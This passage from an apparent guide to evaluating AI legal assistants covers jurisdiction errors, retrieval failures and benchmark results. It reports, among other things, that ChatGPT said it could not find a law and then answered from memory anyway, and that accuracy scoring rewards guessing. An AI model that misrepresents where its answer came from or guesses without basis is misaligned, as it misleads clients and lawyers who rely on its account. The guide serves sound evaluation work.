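A perfect score on 50 questions is consistent with an assistant that gets about one answer in 17 wrong. Even with 300 questions, a tester who spreads them evenly over all fifty states learns little about any one state. With only six questions per state, an assistant that answers every California question correctly could still plausibly have an error rate of up to 39% there. A firm that practices in two states should ask nearly all its questions about those two.

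The calculation also assumes that each question is a separate trial. The five versions of the studio question share one set of facts and mostly test different things, so they don't count as five trials of the same ability. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* used 1,647 questions drawn from only 40 templates. An assistant that misunderstands one template can fail in dozens of states, and one that handles all 40 well might still struggle with a new one. For the same number of questions, a test gives better evidence if it covers more rules and repeats each one less often.

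### Why agreement between models is a bad filter

If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to confirm each answer, 300 questions take 100 hours. One shortcut is to keep only the draft questions on which several models give the same answer. This removes many badly written questions, but also questions about the rare rules that the test is meant to cover.

Suppose a tester drafts 50 questions on common rules and 50 on rare ones. Three models each answer 95% of the common questions and 40% of the rare ones correctly, and their errors are independent. If the tester keeps only the questions that all three models answer correctly, about 43 common questions and three rare ones remain. A new assistant with the same accuracy on each type would score 67.5% on the full set and about 91% on the remaining questions.

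Another problem is that real models' errors aren't independent. If all three models give the federal threshold for California, their agreement keeps the question in the test with a wrong answer key. Disagreement is more useful for deciding what the lawyer should review first, because it often marks an unclear question or a local rule that some of the models get wrong.

### Keeping the answers out of the model and the prompt

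A model may have seen published questions in training, or may find the answers if it can search the web. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a project that wrote a private version of a public arithmetic test and found that several families of models did up to 13% worse on it. Section 675 can appear in the training data because models are supposed to know it, but the answer to this particular question should not.

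The Thai project keeps its 500 test cases secret, publishes 498 similar ones and holds the remaining 672 in reserve in case the secret ones leak. The published files contain a marker string that developers can use to filter them out of training data. For each of the 13 models tested on both the public and secret cases, the two scores differed by no more than 0.16 points out of 10, so a new model that did much better on the public cases may have been trained on them. Zheng and colleagues also kept a set of practice bar exam questions private, partly for copyright reasons.

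A firm can do much the same on a small scale. It should keep its questions off the web and use an account whose provider doesn't train on what customers type. It can also change the facts so that the answer changes. If the California helper worked one hour on each of four Saturdays for $20 an hour, total wages would be $80 and the studio would not be an employer. An assistant that still answers that the studio is an employer may be repeating an answer from its training data, or may have learned that California's threshold is low without learning the number.

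The wording of a prompt can give away the answer. "Does California's definition differ from the federal one?" suggests that it does, and "even though she paid less than $1,500" reveals which threshold to reject. If the question cites section 675, the assistant doesn't have to find the relevant section. The tester should describe the facts as a client would and ask whether the owner has to pay the state's unemployment tax. The tester should also start a new conversation for each version, because an assistant that has just answered for Texas can guess that the change of state matters.

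The version that names no state is the easiest to spoil, because a street name, an area code or a saved user profile can reveal the location. If the assistant then answers for California without asking, it may have had good reason to. Before running this version, the tester should clear the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and check which location settings it can read.

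## Checking whether the assistant applies the right jurisdiction's law

An assistant can give a user the wrong state's law because she never said where she was, or because it mixed up the rules after she told it. These failures need separate tests. The first uses prompts that name no jurisdiction, to check whether the assistant notices that the answer depends on one. The second uses prompts that do name a jurisdiction, to check whether the assistant applies the right rule and cites that jurisdiction's law.

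### When the user names no place

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They wrote each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese and removed anything that pointed to a country. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, by giving no instructions, asking for a direct and concise answer, or telling the model to give only a single best answer. A bilingual annotator who didn't know which model had written each answer labeled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they mainly used.

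| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another place's rules | Several places compared | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
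| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

In English, the instruction to give one answer tripled the share of answers based on US rules, to 74.5%, and almost eliminated comparisons. In Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules whatever the instructions. A law firm that tells its assistant to be decisive may therefore make it worse at noticing that a location is missing. The tester should use the same system prompt that the firm's lawyers will have.

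The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese-developed models used US rules 81.1% of the time, more often than the American ones (69.6%). Across all three system prompts, Gemini 3 Flash used US rules in 53.9% of its English answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 49.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.3% and GPT-5.4 in 25.0%. Qwen3.5-9B used Chinese rules in 68.3% of its Chinese answers, DeepSeek-Chat in 47.8% and Qwen3-8B in 37.8%. All seven models leaned the same way under every system prompt. A shop owner in Sacramento who asks about overtime in Chinese could get an answer about Chinese labor law.

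These percentages don't predict how often an American client will get the wrong state's law. The prompts were noun phrases, whereas a real client might mention dollars or a county office. The labels also identify only the country, so an answer marked "US" might give federal law or New York's. An answer that opened with "In the United States" got the same label as one that never mentioned the country, although only the second would mislead a careful reader. No label covered answers that asked where the user was.

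Real questions produced lower rates. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 English queries that people had typed into chatbots and checked whether three models assumed an American setting when the query didn't indicate one. The models did so in about 9% of answers without web search and 13% with it. Only 247 of the queries were about law, and for many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, the country hardly matters. An answer also passed if it was labeled as specific to the United States, but that label would not help an American who needs her own state's rule.

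### When the user names the place

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) tests whether models can keep three bodies of law apart when the facts stay the same. It covers 55 legal issues from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law, with seven sets of facts for each, and gives the result under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

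The resulting 6,149 questions come in three formats. Some ask for the result in one named place. Others offer several complete sets of results for all three places and ask which set is right. In matching questions, the model assigns each place a conclusion from a pool. Models also had to cite their legal sources, which were scored against the answer key using F1, described earlier.

| Model | One place: correct answers | One place: citation score | Matching: all three correct | Matching: citation score |
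|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 60.0% | 43.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 60.6% | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 46.1% | 40.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 60.6% | 71.8% | 48.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% | 50.1% |

All five models also chose the right complete set at least 98% of the time. Omitting a statute lowers the citation score, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the citations were false. If the key lists two statutes and a model cites only one, it scores 67% for that question without citing anything wrong.

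Yang and colleagues interpret the low matching scores as a failure to connect each conclusion with the right legal system, but GPT-5.6's score may have another cause. The model got all three places right on 43.7% of the matching questions, and its scores for each place were only slightly higher: 47.6% for China, 46.6% for California and 50.7% for Germany. If those scores cover the same questions, it got all three places wrong on at least three-quarters of the questions where it made any mistake. A model that confused California with Germany would usually still get China right. Getting all three wrong would be expected if the scoring program couldn't read the reply, though the paper doesn't explain the pattern.

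The way Yang and colleagues selected the questions is another reason for doubt. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently gave the same answer and cited sources consistent with the approved ones. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question. Requiring models to agree probably removed many questions about rare rules, so the near-perfect scores for a single place are weak evidence of how models handle those rules. The filter also makes the matching scores harder to believe, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to pass every matching question, yet their successors missed more than half. A difference in the instructions or the scoring seems more likely than that the new versions lost that much legal knowledge.

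Claude's 86.9% is easier to interpret, because no Claude model helped select the questions. It suggests that a strong model can usually distinguish three legal systems but still gets about one question in eight wrong. American states might be harder to distinguish, since California and Nevada, unlike California and Germany, share a language and much of their legal vocabulary.

A firm can run a state version of the test with the pottery studio, which counts as an employer in Oregon and California but not in Texas. The tester asks about each state in a separate conversation, then asks about all three together. The tester records which threshold the assistant applies to each state, because the studio is an employer in both Oregon and California, and a yes or no answer wouldn't show whether the assistant had swapped their thresholds.

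### What to do about a missing location

An assistant that doesn't know the location can ask for it, infer it and say so, compare several places, or explain only general principles. Wang and Suresh recommend asking, or giving a brief warning about scope, when a question clearly depends on local institutions. If the assistant gives one country's rules before it knows the location, they want it to say at the start of the answer which country it is assuming.

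Asking the user which jurisdiction applies is the safest choice when someone is there to reply. It works less well in an automated process that drafts fifty letters overnight, because one question could hold up the whole batch. Inferring the jurisdiction saves a step and is reasonable when the evidence is good, such as a court's name at the top of an uploaded complaint. The language of the prompt is poor evidence. The assistant should state even a good inference at the start, so that a lawyer can correct it before reading the rest.

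A comparison is useful if the client is choosing between two states, or if the user can't yet say which one matters. It becomes unwieldy with many states, and each one added is another chance for error. General principles suit a student who wants to know what unemployment insurance is, but they are almost useless to an owner who needs to know whether $1,320 in wages is over the limit.

Suppose the studio owner writes, "I paid a helper $110 a day for twelve Saturdays between July and September. I've had no other staff this year or last. Do I owe unemployment tax?" A bad reply would be: "No. You owe unemployment tax only if you pay $1,500 in a quarter or have someone working in 20 different weeks. You are below both limits." The figures are right for the federal tax, but the reply doesn't mention that another tax exists.

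A better reply would be: "Which state does your helper work in? You don't owe the federal tax, because you paid less than $1,500 in the quarter and had help in fewer than 20 weeks. State tax is separate. On these facts you would owe it in California but not in Texas." This gives the owner the federal answer, which applies in every state, and the two examples show her why the assistant asked about the state.

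### How often assistants ask

Without special training or instructions, models have rarely asked for missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, on questions with details of time, place, population or field removed. None of the questions was specifically legal. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in at most 1.7% of runs. It stated an assumption in 5% to 43% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and otherwise carried on as if nothing were missing. Its citations supported its claims about as well as when the details were included, so a reader who checked them would not have noticed that the report answered a different question.

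In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because the agents may have noticed the gap more often when it was serious. But the comparisons do show that a label such as "assuming California" can't fix an answer if the assumption is wrong.

Models may not ask for clarification even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models questions with several possible meanings, including some that depended on the country. Most models recognized the ambiguity 60% to 80% of the time when asked to judge it, although they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time, and they did so less when given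 relevant passages. An assistant that searches statutes might therefore be less likely to ask which state the question concerns, because finding any statute makes the question look answerable.

Tests of legal consultations show similar results. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated clients in 461 American and Chinese cases. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, asked 57.6% of the follow-up or verification questions that legal experts considered necessary, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 35.5%. These scores cover questions about all kinds of facts, with no separate figure for questions about jurisdiction. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, the researchers had to instruct models to ask a question because some otherwise predicted a verdict without asking any.

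Training can change the habit. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when clarification is worthwhile, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. A firm needs both measures. If half the test questions name a state, an assistant that always asks will catch every missing location but make the right decision only 50% of the time.

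### Whether users put up with questions

People seem to tolerate questions well if they are relevant and easy to find. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard Google model with a version trained to ask about the user's situation. The standard model asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies, and the trained one in 88%. When 130 people tried both on their own health questions, they preferred the trained version on helpfulness and on how well it fit their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would choose next time. The trained version also had a different screen layout, so the questions may not fully explain these preferences.

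The placement of questions made a large difference in an earlier round of the same research. When the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some thought the questions were rhetorical. A tester should mark down an assistant that gives six paragraphs of federal law and asks which state the user is in only in the last line.

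The number of questions matters too. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of assistants that write database queries, researchers told an assistant to ask ten questions before answering. On average, about five concerned a real ambiguity, three were unimportant, and the user couldn't answer the other two. In the studio's case, the state and the type of work matter much more than the owner's age or the name of her business.

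Asking clarifying questions can also make users check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a hotel or an apartment, and half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing its recommendation. Those who answered questions found it little effort and were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% of faults in the part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% of faults elsewhere.

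A lawyer who has just told an assistant that her client is in California could easily assume that the threshold it gives is California's, though lawyers checking legal advice may be more careful than people choosing earbuds. When the assistant asks which state the client is in, a tester should therefore supply the state and mark the answer that follows too.

### When the user's location doesn't decide the law

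The better reply to the studio owner asked where her helper works, because the place of work usually determines which state's unemployment tax applies. If the owner lives in Austin and her studio is in Sacramento, California's threshold applies to the helper's wages. An assistant that asked only "What state are you in?" would apply the wrong law if she truthfully answered "Texas."

Each state has its own *choice-of-law rules* for deciding which law governs a dispute connected to more than one place. Many contracts name the law that governs them, and courts usually apply it, with exceptions. Suppose a designer who lives and works in California signs an employment contract with a noncompete agreement and a clause choosing Texas law. Section 925 of California's Labor Code generally lets her void the clause if the employer required it as a condition of the job, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate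 it. An assistant therefore needs to check both what the contract says and where she lives and works to determine which state's law applies.

In an injury case, the law that applies can depend on both where the accident happened and which court hears the case. Suppose two drivers from Tennessee collide in Alabama, and the injured driver was 10% at fault. Alabama courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened, and under Alabama law an injured person who was even slightly at fault generally recovers nothing for the other driver's negligence. A Tennessee court also starts with the law of the place of injury, but it may apply Tennessee law if Tennessee has a stronger connection to the dispute, as it might when both drivers live there. Under Tennessee law, the injured driver could recover 90% of her losses.

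The choice of court can also change the deadline, because courts traditionally apply their own time limits even when another state's law governs the rest of the case. Tennessee generally allows one year to sue over an injury, while Alabama allows two. If an assistant correctly recommends Tennessee for its fault rule but gives Alabama's deadline, the client could sue too late and lose her claim. A federal court hearing a state-law claim between citizens of different states uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, so suing in federal court doesn't avoid the problem.

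For a question like the Tennessee one, the answer key should give credit for identifying the facts that matter (where the crash happened, where both drivers live and where she plans to sue) and for saying that the result could differ between courts. For a test with a single right answer, the tester can put the owner's Austin address in the assistant's saved profile and mention in the prompt that the helper works in Sacramento. An assistant that answers no has probably followed the profile.

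## Checking whether looking up the law removes the errors

An assistant that has identified the right state still needs the text of that state's law. In tests, retrieval prevents many errors about local rules, but many remain, often because the model was not given the right text.

### Where a search loses a local rule

A legal retrieval system can lose a local rule at any of six steps: choosing the collection, splitting the texts, searching, selecting passages, answering and citing. Research agents also pick their own search terms and can search again after reading the results.

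City and county rules are the most likely to be missing from the collection. Local codes are scattered across commercial websites designed for reading in a browser, and no central list shows which company hosts each city's code. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) gathered the codes of 9,239 cities and counties. Their public release covers 2,309 of the country's 3,144 counties and keeps one code for each, either the county's own or its largest city's, whichever is longer. A café owner in a county's second-largest city could search it and find only another government's rules. Even her own city's ordinance might not settle the question, because a state or county rule can override it. Peskoff and colleagues leave that problem to later versions.

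Collections of state law have gaps too. According to Hariri and Ho, the Pile of Law, an earlier collection, included state codes but no state regulations. Other rules come from court decisions. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares the results of Lexis's and Westlaw's AI survey tools on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim that rests mostly on case law. For most states, the Lexis tool reported finding no statutes or regulations. That may be accurate, but a hurried lawyer could take it to mean that those states don't allow the claim. The Westlaw tool returned results for more places but had no entry for Mississippi. An older Westlaw product, which uses index tags instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty states.

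Splitting legal texts into pieces can separate a rule from its limits. Vermont's statute on extended unemployment benefits still contains two wage tests in consecutive paragraphs. The old test, 1.5 times the wages in the worker's highest quarter, applies only to benefit years that began before March 7, 1993. The current test is 40 times the weekly benefit. Each paragraph opens with the dates it covers. If a program splits the older paragraph right after those dates, the model receives an expired test that looks current. The Pile of Law divided its state codes into 150 even sections, so a split could easily fall in the middle of a statute.

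A search can miss a rule that is worded unusually. STARA, a statutory research tool developed at Stanford, narrows each state's code with keyword filters to save computing time. In one large test it missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on two questions: whether people on unemployment benefits may look only for part-time work, and whether the state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. States word these rules in many different ways. Local rules may be especially easy to miss, because a legislature that departs from the usual rule often has to word it differently.

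Searching by meaning avoids some of those misses but also brings in texts that are only similar. For the studio question, a program that keeps the five best matches might keep five definitions of "employer" from other states, unless it filters out those states' laws first. The wrong text can also come from another area of law. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Westlaw's and Lexis's tools often cited employment discrimination laws when asked about unemployment insurance.

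A model can misread the law even when it has the right text. Utah's code bars the state from recovering attorney fees and costs when the state's own mistake caused an overpayment. A model searching for a waiver could easily mistake this provision for one, but the person still has to repay the benefits. The rule most jurisdictions follow can also interfere with how the model reads the text, as it may have done in Doyle and Tucker's tests.

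The citation may then hide the error. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, someone loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs on May 1 and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The assistant says yes and cites the federal rule on appeal deadlines. The rule sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary cases, but 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If she asked in the second week of June, the same mistake would make her think she had missed the deadline, although she had until June 30.

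An assistant can also give the right answer but rely on the wrong source. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on lease questions, recommends against giving full marks to an answer that reaches the expected conclusion by applying the law for a different kind of tenancy. In the Texas version of the studio question, an assistant can make the same kind of mistake by correctly answering no but citing the federal statute.

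When an assistant gets the California studio question right only with section 675 pasted into the prompt, a tester can find which step failed. She starts with the passages the assistant used originally, if the product shows them. If section 675 isn't among them, she searches the collection for it by number. If she finds it, the assistant's search or selection failed; otherwise the section is missing from the collection, and rewording the question won't help.

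### Westlaw, Lexis and STARA on state unemployment law

The most direct test of retrieval on state rules is *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which Mohamed Afane and colleagues published in March 2026. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieval.) They tested three tools that survey many states at once on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench, the set based on the Labor Department's comparison of unemployment laws. Two of the tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, are commercial products, and some of the same researchers had helped to develop the third, STARA. STARA splits each legal code along the code's own headings and attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision. A language model then judges whether each provision that passes the keyword filters is relevant.

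| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval, from Hariri and Ho | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, after rechecking | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The comparison with standard retrieval is approximate, because Hariri and Ho used a smaller set of yes-or-no questions.

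Westlaw AI too often answered yes, producing 596 false positives. Asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited four provisions, one of them about child support and none of which allows this. It also classified 41 states as defining "employer" differently from federal law. Only 21 states have different thresholds on the Labor Department's list for January 2026, so if the thresholds were what mattered, at least 20 of the 41 classifications were wrong.

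Lexis+ AI had the opposite weakness and found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key. This is probably the more dangerous error for a lawyer, because she can check a false positive by reading the statutes it cites but has no citation to check when the tool misses a provision.

Neither commercial tool did much better than a program that gives the same answer every time. The published error counts imply that about 40% of the correct answers were yes, so a program that always answered no would have been right about 60% of the time. The paper's baseline, a program that always answers yes, has a reported F1 of 0.67, higher than either commercial tool's, but that figure assumes that half the correct answers were yes. At 40%, the baseline's F1 would be about 0.57, lower than Westlaw AI's.

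Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepted at most 300 characters per query. For a question about farm labor, the other two tools received more than 1,500 characters explaining what counts as a farm and which differences from federal law matter. Westlaw AI received only three short sentences of instructions and thresholds around the question. Afane and colleagues report that they shortened only the context and kept the questions identical. But in one of their two published examples, the other tools were asked about alcohol and drug provisions, while Westlaw AI was asked whether employers before the most recent one count in cases of gross misconduct. Unless this is a printing error, some of Westlaw AI's wrong answers may have been answers to different questions.

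Lexis+ AI could give different answers depending on how many states a user selected. Afane and colleagues compared its full fifty-state survey with queries about three states at a time, using 24 questions about whether a state excludes elected officials, National Guard members or policymaking positions from unemployment coverage. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% in the three-state mode, which implies that eight changes fixed an error and four introduced one. Westlaw AI was consistent because it answered yes to all 24 questions, but seven of those answers were wrong. The sample is small and covers only three types of question, but the results are a good reason for a firm to test an assistant in the mode its lawyers will use.

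### When the answer key was wrong

In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision where the Labor Department's comparison had none. Afane and colleagues checked each of these apparent false positives against the state's code. STARA was right in 135 cases, where the department's lawyers had missed the provision. It made reasoning errors in another 44, many involving expired provisions that remain in the code, and cited the wrong state's law in the other two. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

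Some of the omissions matter to people who owe money. The department's comparison lists only financial hardship as a reason for California to waive repayment of benefits, but Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also excuses people who were not at fault if recovering the money would be against "equity and good conscience". Michigan had the most omissions, with nine out of 31 questions.

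The corrected score is less secure than the original one. Nobody rechecked the cases where neither STARA nor the department found such a rule in a state, so both could have missed some. Other corrections depended on judgment. STARA identified five more states with self-employment assistance, which lets people collect unemployment benefits while starting a business. California and Washington had authorized such programs but didn't run one. Minnesota's program had a different name but, in the researchers' view, the same function. Since some of the researchers had worked on STARA, a blind review by outside lawyers would have been more convincing.

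Afane and colleagues also didn't fully recheck the commercial tools, so comparing those tools' original scores with STARA's 92% would be unfair. On the three question types they checked for all three tools, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 5 of Westlaw AI's 47. But the correction can't account for the whole gap, because even if Westlaw AI had said yes in all 135 cases the department missed, its accuracy would have been only about 66%. A full recheck might have lowered Lexis+ AI's score, because it usually said no.

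STARA's accuracy takes time. One question across all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours to process, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once, while both companies advertise surveys in minutes. STARA is still far faster than the team of federal lawyers that spends six months on the comparison. Lexis announced a new survey feature in April 2026, so the scores may not apply to its current product.

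### AI products against lawyers

Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools, and *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still cites those figures. The Magesh study first appeared in 2024, so its figures shouldn't be used as an estimate for current products.

By July 2025, some AI products were outscoring lawyers on legal research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study published that October, gave 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers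 scored 69%. The lawyers may have lost some marks because their shorter answers left out elements that the answer key required.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on questions about a single jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both. ChatGPT had web search by default, while legal products often search only their own databases, which might explain the difference. But with only 14 questions, chance could also explain it. Counsel Stack timed out on the only fifty-state survey, and one zero is enough to take five or six points off an average over 14 questions. On the same survey, Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers but cited too little of the states' own law.

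The study also made finding the right law easier than it would be in practice. The prompts told each product which jurisdiction to search, because some products need the user to set a filter. Two prompts named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Vals AI corrected and reran one question and discarded the other. On the discarded question, the lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed the error and applied the correct jurisdiction's law, which is encouraging, though it is only one question.

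The published results did not include Westlaw or Lexis, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the products that remained may have been better than average.

### What research agents can do in 2026

Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI built a harder test for agents. Fifteen practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions, open pages, and search for passages in the material they had collected. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement on a checklist averaging nine items and all its cited sources held up. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three lawyers slightly more often than the individual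 lawyers' grades did.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, got 42.9% of the questions fully right with tools and only 8.7% without them. The other models also did much worse without tools, with an average drop of 22.5 points. Most of the fully correct answers therefore depended on looking up the law. With tools, Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points, so most of its failures were partly right answers.

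The best newer models do better. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.29% each. The test has 208 private questions, so the leader was only one question ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 got 43.75% on the same questions, which puts the improvement since the first half of the year at about 12 points. But GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.08%, so a firm should rerun its own test after an upgrade.

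The best score was 80% in health law but only 45.5% in family law, which is made up largely of state rules. The family category has just 22 questions, but the models' average score was also lowest there, at 15.9%.

Questions that compare jurisdictions also seem harder. In the paper, the models got 21.5% of these fully right, compared with 27.2% of all questions. But there were only 48 of them, and the 95% confidence interval is 14.6% to 28.8%, so the gap could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for a wider group of 116 questions in which the agent had to reconcile several authorities. The models got 20.4% of these right and 29.9% of the rest, and every model did worse on them.

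Another 4.3% of the answers met every requirement on the checklist but failed the source check because a web address was invalid or didn't lead to the authority the agent had named. A lawyer would have found the substance correct but would have had to find the supporting authority herself.

### Rules that differ by county

States run SNAP, the federal food stamp program, under rules that differ from place to place. In ten states, counties or other local bodies administer it. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 230 questions like those recipients ask. The June results separate the effect of searching the web from the effect of asking the user for more details.

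| What the model could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately, without searching | 42.9% |
| Search the web | 49.5% |
| Ask follow-up questions | 50.0% |
| Do both | 56.3% |

Asking the user helped about as much as searching, and doing both helped more than either alone. But searching didn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 47.4% to 41.8% when it could search but not ask.

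Median scores were about the same in states where counties run the program (55.8%) and states that run it centrally (57.4%), so local administration by itself doesn't seem to cause many errors. The models had more trouble with the procedures of particular offices, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Much of that information is in unpublished internal manuals, so a web search can't find it. In the October update of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. The best score in June was 71.7%, but the benchmark had a new version number by October, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

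There seems to be no similar public test of agents on court rules or judges' standing orders. Peskoff and colleagues note that LegalBench has no tasks on local ordinances.

### New York City's chatbot

An official source can also be wrong about its own law. In fall 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to help business owners check city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. It wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also got the minimum wage wrong.

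Two of these answers seem to give the generic rule instead of the local one. Federal law doesn't require shops to take cash or landlords to accept vouchers, but New York City's law does. This doesn't explain the answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them. Local rules therefore can't fully explain the city's failure.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online after the errors became public. The city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. It also added a warning not to treat the responses as legal advice, even though the tool was meant to tell owners what the law required of them. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken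 it down by February 4. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that city agencies still use other AI tools, including ChatGPT for drafting emails.

California is taking more care with AskCA, an assistant for state and local services, than New York took with its chatbot. In September 2026, Stanford RegLab (2026), the research group behind STARA, announced that it would evaluate AskCA independently. In New York, reporters found the chatbot's errors after the public had begun using it.

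### Whether better agents will close the gap

The optimistic case starts with how much models improve when they can look things up. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8.7% to 42.9% on the same questions, and later models gained another 12 points within months. STARA shows that a careful search of state codes can find provisions that federal lawyers missed. A rule like California's $100 threshold should be among the easiest to look up, because it is a plain number in one current section that anyone can read online. An agent that checks the state's official site should rarely get it wrong.

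However, more searching hasn't reliably produced better answers. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 and did far better. The top score is still below 56%, though the questions are much harder than asking for a single threshold. No agent can find a rule that nobody has published. When a city ordinance, a county rule and a state statute all touch the same question, an agent that finds all three still has to work out which one controls.

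Each case is convincing for a different kind of rule. Errors about a single, current state statute will probably become rare as more assistants search official codes. Accuracy on rules that combine several layers of law should improve more slowly, since every model tested so far does worse when it has to reconcile authorities. For an unpublished office procedure or an order on one judge's web page, progress depends more on agencies and courts than on AI developers.

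In the 2025 study, Vals AI found that ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular law or judgment and then answered from memory anyway. Some of those answers earned partial credit. The search was supposed to replace memory as the source for local rules, so there is good reason to include a version of the studio question with the text withheld in a test.

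## Measuring whether the assistant declines when it should

Vals AI gave ChatGPT partial credit for answers from memory. Such scoring favors assistants that guess, because a reply that said only "I couldn't find it" would probably have scored lower. Testers need scoring that rewards assistants for declining when they have no basis for an answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system gets right, so a declined question counts the same as a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of guessing Nevada's wage threshold correctly. If a correct answer scores one point, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores zero. An assistant built to maximize accuracy will therefore guess, even though the guess has a 70% chance of being wrong.

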